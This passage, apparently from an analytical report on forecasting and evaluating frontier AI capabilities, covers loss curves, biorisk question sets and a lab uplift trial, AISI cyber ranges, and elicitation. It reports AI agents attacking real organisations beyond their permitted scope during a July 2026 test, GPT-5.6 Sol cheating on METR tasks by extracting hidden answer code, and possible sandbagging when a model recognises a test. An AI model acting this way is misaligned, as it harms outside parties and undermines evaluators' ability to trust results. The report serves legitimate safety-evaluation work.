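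Another weakness Pachocki lists is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27% of the avoidable error if this floor were 0.50, but 64% if it were 0.65. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence, so a flattening curve could be mistaken for a sign that the model has stopped improving.

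### Why reasoning escapes the measure

Anyone who judged OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 by pretraining loss alone would have missed most of it. On OpenAI's chart, loss barely changed between the two models, which are almost three years apart. Over the same period, the company's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose from 125.8 to 153.8.

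Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve and a comparison of the two measures. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he used AECI, the company's internal version of Epoch's index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
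|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The first and last rows differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

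The perplexity test measures how well the base model predicts a fixed text, one token at a time. A reasoning model such as o1 or o3 writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it solve problems it could not solve by answering immediately. Those steps are not part of the test text. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to produce better steps, but it comes after the stage that the developer measures. Pachocki also acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity.

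Post-training can also make the same base model much more capable. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports a long run of log-linear improvement from reinforcement learning, meaning that performance rose by about the same amount each time the training effort was multiplied by a given factor. A developer could therefore continue such training for months and make the model considerably stronger without changing its published pretraining loss.

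Perplexity can mislead even when models don't use reasoning. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, on a test with two possible answers to each question, a model that puts 80% probability on its preferred answer and is right 80% of the time has a loss of 0.50. A model that puts 99.99% on its preferred answer and is right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.92, because the logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The second model gets half as many questions wrong but has higher perplexity.

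Loss still has a narrower use despite these objections. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool and says it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Raschka notes that it still tracks performance well in practice. A large fall in loss is therefore a good reason to expect a stronger model, provided that post-training is at least as good as before. However, flat loss is only weak evidence that a model's capabilities have stayed the same.

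### Comparing one developer's figure with another's

Loss depends on the text as well as the model. OpenAI's codebase is private, so a model is less likely to have seen the test text in training. But outsiders cannot recompute the scores and have to trust OpenAI's figures. If OpenAI published the text, the next model could train on it and score well without being more capable.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be due to measurement. But every model predicts the same text, so much of the random error should cancel in comparisons between them. A small sample of one company's code may also favour models trained on more code of the same kind, which would be a more serious problem. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as something developers adjust to improve results.

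Loss on code may also be a poor guide to ability in the subject of concern. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures perplexity on 546 separate domains, because a single score on mixed text hides differences between them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers can measure perplexity on scientific or technical text during training, before ordinary benchmarks are informative. A regulator worried about biological weapons should ask for the loss on biology text. A low loss would still show only familiarity with the field, not an ability to do laboratory work.

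Comparisons between companies have a further problem, because companies split text into tokens differently. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, point out that this creates systematic differences in perplexity. A tokeniser that packs more text into each token leaves the model with fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token is higher for the same quality of prediction. The solution is to divide by the amount of text:

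bits per byte = *L* / (ln 2 × bytes per token).

Dividing a model's loss per token by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it from natural-log units to bits, and dividing by the average number of bytes per token removes the effect of token size. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.76 and averages 4.0 bytes per token, while model B has a loss of 0.80 and averages 4.4. Model A's loss is then 0.76 / (0.693 × 4.0) = 0.274 bits per byte, and model B's is 0.80 / (0.693 × 4.4) = 0.262, so B is the better predictor even though its loss per token is higher.

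The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI switched to a tokeniser with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens hold more text on average and OpenAI's chart does not correct for the switch, the chart understates the improvement between those two models.

Microsoft has provided the only direct comparison so far. With OpenAI's permission, it measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokeniser, so the figures need no conversion. But labs' scores are not generally directly comparable, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says, according to PYMNTS. The comparison also covers only base models, and two with equal scores could become very different products after post-training.

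### Extending a trend to a model that does not exist yet

A forecaster has to predict an untrained model's loss before using it to predict anything else. In a post for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

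The forecast depends heavily on which line is used. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to the top of Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five months and to the bottom in six. At the old rate, this would take 2.7 to 3.6 years. Anyone using the old line would also not have foreseen the change, because it predicts a fall of less than 0.02 over the nine months after February 2026, while the new line predicts 0.12. These predictions differ by more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

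Whether the new rate will last depends on its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and a large stock of unused computing power in quick succession. On this account, the steep line reflects a period of catching up and should flatten. gw does not claim to know this is right, only that other explanations would need to be better. OpenAI's explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and to a smaller extent to automation, although he adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. He thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If AI systems come to drive the research, progress could be even faster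 than the steep line suggests.

I put more weight on the catching-up explanation for the 2026 data because the company best placed to know the causes largely agrees with it. But a regulator planning for the next model should not count on the old rate returning.

### Scores of earlier models

Test scores avoid the main weakness of loss because they include the effects of post-training. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common method called relative capability assessment, in which a developer compares a new model with an earlier one it has already judged safe, using the same benchmarks and prompting methods for both. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, for example, the developer infers that its biological risk is no higher than the earlier model's.

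This works best for models behind the frontier. A model that beats all its predecessors has no stronger reference model to be compared with, so the forecaster has to extrapolate. The Forum warns that a qualitatively new ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate assessment even when the model looks weaker on older benchmarks.

Trends within a family can break as well. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in the middle to second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's models accounted for nearly all of the acceleration. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their growth also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later. Applying the industry's trend to Anthropic in early 2025 would have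 predicted the acceleration too soon, while extrapolating Anthropic's own past trend a year later would have missed it.

The charts in Anthropic's December disclosure provide this kind of evidence for three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released. According to 机器之心, the November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and a significantly higher index score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. This gives some support to the unnamed employees who told Axios that the company had far more powerful models in reserve. The charts are better evidence than the employees' description because they compare the internal models with known ones on a named scale, but the scores are Anthropic's own and don't show which dangerous tasks the November model can do.

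### How much margin to leave

A forecast is only useful for safety if the forecaster knows how wrong it might be. A forecaster who had only Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 could draw a straight line through them. The line rises by 10 index points for a fall of 0.028 in loss, so it predicts a score of about 128 at o3's loss of 0.902. o3 scored 149, so the forecast was 21 points too low. Forecasting from the scores of earlier models is more accurate when the training method changes less. Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet scored 130 and 133, which would suggest 136 for the next model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140, so that forecast was 4 points too low.

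Suppose experts expect a dangerous capability to appear at an index score of 165, and a forecast for an unseen model gives 150. The model looks safe if the forecast's margin of error is 4 points, but if the margin is 21 points, its score could reach 171, and the developer should test it and take precautions in the meantime.

The smaller margin is hard to defend on this evidence because it comes from a single forecast. If *n* past forecasts and the next one are alike in every relevant way, each is equally likely to have the largest error. The chance that the next error exceeds all the earlier ones is then

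1 / (*n* + 1).

If a new forecast is as likely as any past one to have the largest error, the chance that it does is 50% with one past forecast and 5% with 19. The 13 models in OpenAI's loss data allow at most 12 forecasts of a model from earlier ones, which leaves a chance of about 8%. Those forecasts would also be of loss, not of performance on a dangerous task.

The formula also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, and a new training method can suddenly make that false. A margin based on past errors should therefore include the errors made when methods changed, unless someone can confirm that the developer has kept the same methods and has not greatly extended its reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures justify a margin of at least 21 points for a forecast from pretraining loss alone. That is three-quarters of the 28 points that OpenAI gained on Epoch's similar scale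 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. With a margin that wide, training figures can seldom clear a frontier model, although they can show early that it needs testing.

Developers can narrow the margin by forecasting over shorter stretches of training. They can save copies of a model during training, test each one, update the forecast for the next, and stop training if the scores rise faster than expected. They should do the same during reinforcement learning, when they can no longer use pretraining loss as a warning.

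## Substitute tasks and simulations for capabilities that cannot be tested directly

Testing a saved copy of a model only helps if a suitable test exists, and for the most serious capabilities a direct test would often be illegal or disastrous. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to attacks on hardened real-world systems. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra against that threshold using public and private benchmarks and expert assessments. This is proxy evaluation, testing a model on a substitute task because nobody can test the real one. The result only measures performance on the substitute, so someone still has to argue for what it implies about the real capability.

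### How evaluators build a proxy

The procedure has five steps, and each one rests on an assumption that a critic can attack.

1. Evaluators describe the harm, including who causes it and with what help. "A person with no laboratory training uses a model to produce a dangerous virus" is one such description. It leaves out a trained biologist with the same model, who may be the greater danger.
2. They split the harm into the steps that a person or model would have to complete. This assumes that the list is complete and that a real attacker would follow it. A capable model might find a route that skips the hardest step.
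3. They choose a safe substitute for each step, such as a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The substitute has to need the same skills and be about as difficult.
4. They run the tests, on the assumption that their elicitation was good enough and that the model did not hold back because it recognised a test.
5. They argue back to the real task. This assumes that someone who can do the steps separately can also do them together, outside the conditions that the evaluators arranged.

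Evaluators can partly check the third assumption. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose describing tasks along several dimensions and calculating how similar any two are. A proxy would have to predict performance on other tasks within a set distance before anyone used it to draw conclusions about a dangerous one. Their example threshold is an out-of-sample *R*² above 0.25, a low bar that can leave almost three-quarters of the variation in performance on the other task unexplained. Evaluators also have to validate the proxy on harmless tasks similar to the dangerous one, so whether the result extends to the dangerous task is still a matter of judgement.

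### Why success rates for separate steps do not simply multiply

It is tempting to do the fifth step by arithmetic. If people succeed at each of five steps half the time, multiplying gives 0.5^5, or about 3%, for the whole project. The correct formula is

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …,

where each factor is the chance of completing a step given success at all the earlier ones. The shortcut replaces these factors with the average success rate at each step, which is only valid if success at one step says nothing about success at the next.

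In practice, success at one step is usually a good predictor of success at the others. Suppose that half the people are capable and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, so the shortcut of multiplying the averages for five steps gives about 3%. But the capable people finish all five steps 59% of the time and the others almost never do, so about 30% of the whole group finishes.

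The shortcut also fails when people can retry a step. Someone who can try a step *k* times, with an independent chance *p* of success each time, completes it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With three tries, a step with a 50% chance of success per try is completed 87.5% of the time, and five such steps in a row are completed 51% of the time. Retrying helps only if people notice that they have failed and are able to start again. In a secret project, some failures would end the attempt by using up a rare material or attracting the police.

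Both errors make the real task look harder than it is, but multiplication can also make it look easier. Evaluators often supply fresh materials for each step, whereas in a real project a small, unnoticed mistake at step two may ruin step four. The best remedy is to test the whole sequence from beginning to end.

### What biology questions measure

Most published evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from question sets, which are cheap and can be marked by a computer. Ho and Berg (2025) found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that such sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets measure different things.

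| Question set | What a model has to do | Main gap, according to Ho and Berg |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, 1,273 of them in biology | Resembles a science quiz; may have been designed mainly to help researchers remove knowledge from models |
| LAB-Bench | Interpret figures, work with biological sequences and find errors in laboratory protocols | The protocol errors are artificial, and a real attacker could look up the correct version |
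| Virology Capabilities Test | Work out what has gone wrong in difficult virology procedures, often from images | Still a written test, so it does not measure manual skill |

Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test by far the most informative of these. Its questions require practical knowledge that is hard to find on the internet, and expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. By June 2025, models had exceeded the expert score on this test and nearly reached the maximum on the other two sets.

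A low score on these sets would be reassuring, because someone who gets no useful answers from a model is unlikely to get much help from it in the laboratory. A high score is harder to interpret. Sceptics argue that the real obstacles are manual skill, which people learn by doing the work, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Ho and Berg think the first objection is somewhat overstated, since expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles. They also note that quite a lot of people already have access to such laboratories. But even if they are right on both points, a model's written answers are not evidence that someone using it would succeed in the laboratory.

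Developers' own tests may come closer to the real task, but outsiders often can't tell what the results mean. In a trial of planning for bioweapons acquisition, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only internet access. Ho and Berg point out that those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. That score is possible only if the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the range.

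### The laboratory trial

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio,

*U* = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it.

They also recommend testing the model alone, to find out whether the people contributed anything or just passed on its answer. For laboratory work, the model can't be tested alone unless it controls equipment.

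Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift with real laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, both with internet access, and gave one group the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and they could retry each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

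The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). The uplift ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the ratio would have been 1.3 if two fewer in the internet group had done so.

Other results favoured the group with models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, they also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that access to AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a small disadvantage,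 no effect and a doubling. For the core sequence of three tasks, the same statistical model estimated a multiplier of 1.32, so cubing the single-task figure, which gives almost 2.9, would overstate the uplift.

A trial of this size had little chance of detecting a doubling. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

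Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates to distinguish, 6.6% and 13.2%. *z*₁ is 1.96 for the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. This gives about 320 people per group, four times as many as the trial had. Hong and colleagues had chosen their sample size for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

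A regulator can use that figure to decide how far to change her mind. A trial like this would find no significant difference 64% of the time if models doubled the odds, and at least 95% of the time if they had no effect. The likelihood ratio is about two-thirds, so someone who thought a doubling 50% likely before the trial should now think it about 40% likely.

The trial is much better evidence against very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning for 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give fivefold as an example. For that uplift, the same formula requires only about 53 people per group. They also recommend that researchers who want to claim safety show that the effect lies within limits set in advance, instead of reporting "no significant difference". The trial's interval ends at 2.62, so by that standard it rules out a fivefold uplift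 for these people and these models, but not a doubling.

Several features of the trial limit what it can show about a real attempt. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, and models might have helped more or less with those parts than with the tasks tested. Participants also had only eight weeks and were paid by the hour, whereas a determined attacker might persist for longer. The models were another limitation because they often produced incorrect genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Of the people with models, 40% never uploaded an image for analysis, although heavier users did no better at cell culture.

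The trial used models from mid-2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back, so the trial probably understates how much current models would help. The size of the difference is unknown, because novices would still need manual skill even with better answers.

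The British government has made a more confident claim. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. The claim is compatible with the trial if the government meant easier tasks, as the cell culture results suggest. But the announcement gives no success rates for the laboratory work, so it should not outweigh a randomised trial with published results.

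Repeating such a trial for every model would be impractical. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their last session. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, which are cheaper to collect, and saving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is too high. The idea is sensible, but fitting the formula requires results from several human trials with different models. The benchmark scores also have to keep rising as models improve, and scores on most of the biology question sets have stopped rising.

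### A simulated company network

Cyber attacks are easier to simulate than laboratory work because an artificial network can run the same software as a real one, and a model can attack it without a person doing any physical work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds such networks, called cyber ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an AISI range named The Last Ones, in which a model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to do the same.

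In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. A newer version finished in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. With only ten attempts, these success rates are very uncertain, as the exact 95% intervals show.

| Model | Range | Completions | 95% interval for the success rate |
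|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

If the true success rate were 7%, the lower limit, there would be only a 2.5% chance of three or more completions in ten attempts. If it were 65%, the upper limit, three or fewer would be equally unlikely. The intervals for the two versions overlap so much that the doubling on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If the versions were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, six or more of those successes would come from the newer version 18% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, where the first had failed, which is additional evidence of a real improvement.

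But three completions are enough to establish a claim of presence, namely that the model can take over this network. They also show that multiplying success rates can be misleading. The first version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. Multiplying that rate by itself 32 times would predict about six completions in a million attempts, but the model completed three in ten. Failures clustered because a model that gets stuck at one step usually can't try the later ones, and an attempt that gets past the hardest steps has a good chance of finishing.

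Unlike a real company's network, The Last Ones gives the attacker access from the start, has nobody defending it, and lacks the defensive software that companies often run. It also doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms. For these reasons, AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had gained access.

A failure on a range can be just as hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI reported that it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

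### A harder network

The institute next removed the most obvious of these weaknesses, which was that earlier ranges contained planted flaws. It built a range called Zero Energy with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network with no planted route to compromise, so a model has to find a way in that the network's designers did not know about.

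Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 74–100%, so luck isn't a plausible explanation. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The institute had seen none of this in its earlier ranges.

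Zero Energy still differs from a real company's network, and the differences do not all affect the results in the same direction. The right-hand column below is an inference from the design, not the institute's finding.

| Feature of Zero Energy | Likely effect compared with a real network |
|---|---|
| No person or AI system responds to an intrusion | Easier |
| Some of Windows' built-in protection for passwords is off, for technical reasons | Easier |
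| A router error let models reach protected internal services from the start | Easier than AISI intended |
| The network is small, with no neglected old systems | Harder, because there are fewer weak points |
| There are no real users | Harder, because the model has nobody to deceive |
| There is no connection to the internet | Harder, because the model cannot fetch tools or information |
| There are no cloud identity services, which most companies use | Unclear |

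The missing human defenders are probably the most important difference. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without help.

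### What the real intrusions of 2026 add

The intrusions of 2026 show that a simulation can understate what a model can do, although people usually worry that it exaggerates. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face reached its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Four versions of Claude also breached the systems of outside organisations. These were live systems that nobody had designed as puzzles with a solution.

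AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, on 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. Agents in the test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. OpenAI counts 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol, while the rest involved another company's models. The instructions had named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope.

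GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but that failure would not have predicted its conduct on the open internet. A range contains only the targets its designers put there, so it leaves out the huge number of other systems on the internet, many of them badly defended. Ranges also measure success against one fixed target, although a real attacker who fails can move on to another. If the attempts were independent, even a model with a 1% chance against each organisation would very probably get into at least one of 300.

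The incidents are weaker evidence than a test in other respects. Nobody knows how many attempts were made, so the incidents can support a claim that a model has a capability, but not an estimate of how often it succeeds. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, makes a similar point in *FrontierCyber* about flaws that models discover in real software. It notes that these results depend on the choice of system, the timing, the operator's set-up and luck, and that nobody can reuse a flaw as a fair test after it has been disclosed.

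Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release did not cause a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the idea that a high benchmark score leads quickly to disaster, but a weaker one to the claim that the model has the capability, because a catastrophe would also require someone who wanted to cause one, a way past the model's safeguards, and defenders who failed to respond in time.

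### Persuasion and self-replication

The same problems arise for other dangerous capabilities. To test persuasion, evaluators can have a model talk to volunteers about a harmless subject and measure how much their opinions change. Volunteers have agreed to take part and pay attention, which probably makes them easier to persuade than someone who can close the chat window. But a half-hour experiment may understate what a model could achieve over months of friendly contact.

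Self-replication means that a model copies itself to new computers and keeps running there. Evaluators can substitute a dummy file for the weights and a sealed network for the internet, then test whether a model can copy the file, rent a server and start a program on it. Success at each task separately would not show that a model could keep its copies running while its developer tried to shut them down. Multiplying the success rates could also underestimate the chance of self-replication, because a model that had made one working copy could use it to make more attempts.

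### The case for harder tests, and its price

The best argument for more realistic tests is that easy ones stop being informative. In April 2026 AISI warned that undefended ranges would soon be unable to distinguish between the strongest models. Its shorter cyber tasks had already begun to have the same problem. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of these tasks, and says that without the limit the models succeed so often that it can't calculate how long a task they can manage. Zero Energy, by contrast, clearly separated both Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol. The result led the NCSC to tell organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

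One objection to substitute tasks is their cost. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* recounts that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt, and its fastest run cost about $50. Almost all of the expense is therefore in the design, and the next model can't score higher than 12 out of 12. A harder test also takes time, and meanwhile a developer may already be using the model for its own work. The delay is worse in biology, because people need weeks to learn and practise the techniques, however quickly the models change.

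The most serious objection is that such tests can be dangerous. According to OpenAI, in the July test the institute had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. It had also turned off safeguards to measure the model's capabilities. Both decisions made the test more realistic, but the internet connection also meant the agents could reach real people. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the NCSC, said that detecting such incidents after the fact would not be enough. The Zero Energy tests all ran without internet access.

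Evaluators can get much of the realism without that danger by bringing real systems into a closed environment. Irregular does this with current commercial software and hardware, without planting any flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on Irregular's easy tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on medium ones from 15% to 30%. Sol did about equally well at both levels, which suggests that a task's label does not always predict how hard a model will find it. AISI has also let models attack a copy of its own computer systems, with the same detection tools and defences. A bank or power company could do the same, and a regulator would learn more about the systems that worry it than it would from tests on an invented company.

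These closed environments mostly lack human defenders. Security staff could defend a range while the model attacks it, but their wages would add to the expense, and results would vary with the team's skill. In April the institute said that future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time response to attacks, which would partly fill this gap. According to Mathur, the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Testing from outside would show whether the Astra models could have got in without the router error.

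## What a failed test proves about a model

A failed test is evidence that a model lacks a capability only to the extent that a model with that capability would have passed. Suppose an examiner thinks it 50% likely that a model can carry out a certain attack. If a capable model would pass her test 90% of the time, one failure lowers her estimate to 9%. If it would pass only 30% of the time, perhaps because a tool is missing, her estimate falls only to 41%. Further failures lower the upper bound on the model's success rate on that test, but any flaw in the test affects every trial.

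*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was as good as possible. An examiner can still make it less likely that a model failed for some reason other than lacking the capability.

### Too little elicitation

Barnett and Thiergart describe how GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. These flaws let a program write more data than it has set aside space for. Another project, Naptime, then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and returns the results to it. With this scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

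That was in 2024. The scaffold still mattered in November 2025, when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, even though newer models get much more training in using tools. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold and less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differed somewhat, but an examiner who assumed that the model would perform best in its developer's own product would have been badly wrong.

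One way to check whether a model failed for lack of tokens is to raise the token budget until the score stops rising. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so more tokens alone would probably not have changed the result. A different scaffold could still raise the score, since a model without the right tool can fail no matter how many tokens it uses.

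The examiners' time is also limited. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, used five tasks, and states that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Someone who stole the weights could spend months on them. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test for misuse is adequate if the examiners are better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities, for instance because they can use versions without safety training. Theft of the weights would remove that advantage. The standard is higher for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no examiner managed to draw out.

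A stronger check is to train the model on a few worked examples of the task, then test it on new problems. Examiners should also give a weaker model the same training. In a hypothetical case, 50 examples raise the weaker model's score from 5% to 9% and the suspect model's from 5% to 60%. The examples taught the weaker model very little, so the suspect model probably had most of the skill already. If both had reached 60%, the training might have taught them the skill. Examiners should worry in that case too, because an attacker with the weights could do the same training.

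Barnett and Thiergart point out that further training needs people who can supply examples. People can supply examples of known kinds of software flaw, but not of a kind that no human has discovered. Further training is therefore least useful for the abilities in which a model exceeds its examiners.

### Broken tasks

Sometimes no model could have passed the test. The task may require a tool that the model doesn't have, or the instructions may be ambiguous. If strong and weak models all fail the same task, or a transcript shows a sensible solution that the scoring program rejected, the examiner should suspect that the task is flawed.

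METR read many of the failed runs from its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation and identified seven problematic tasks. Removing them raised the model's estimated horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the faults had not distorted the comparison between the two models. METR warns that the procedure is biased because it looked for faults only in failed runs, so a task that accepted bad answers would have stayed in the set.

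The copy of the model under test can also be at fault. METR received what became the final version on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the evaluation. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Without the warning, METR might have mistaken the bug's effects for limits of the model.

### How cheating changes the score

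METR could not get a usable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated so often. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

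| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified version of METR's method shows why the estimates differ so much. METR fits a curve that relates success to task length, which can be written as

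P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

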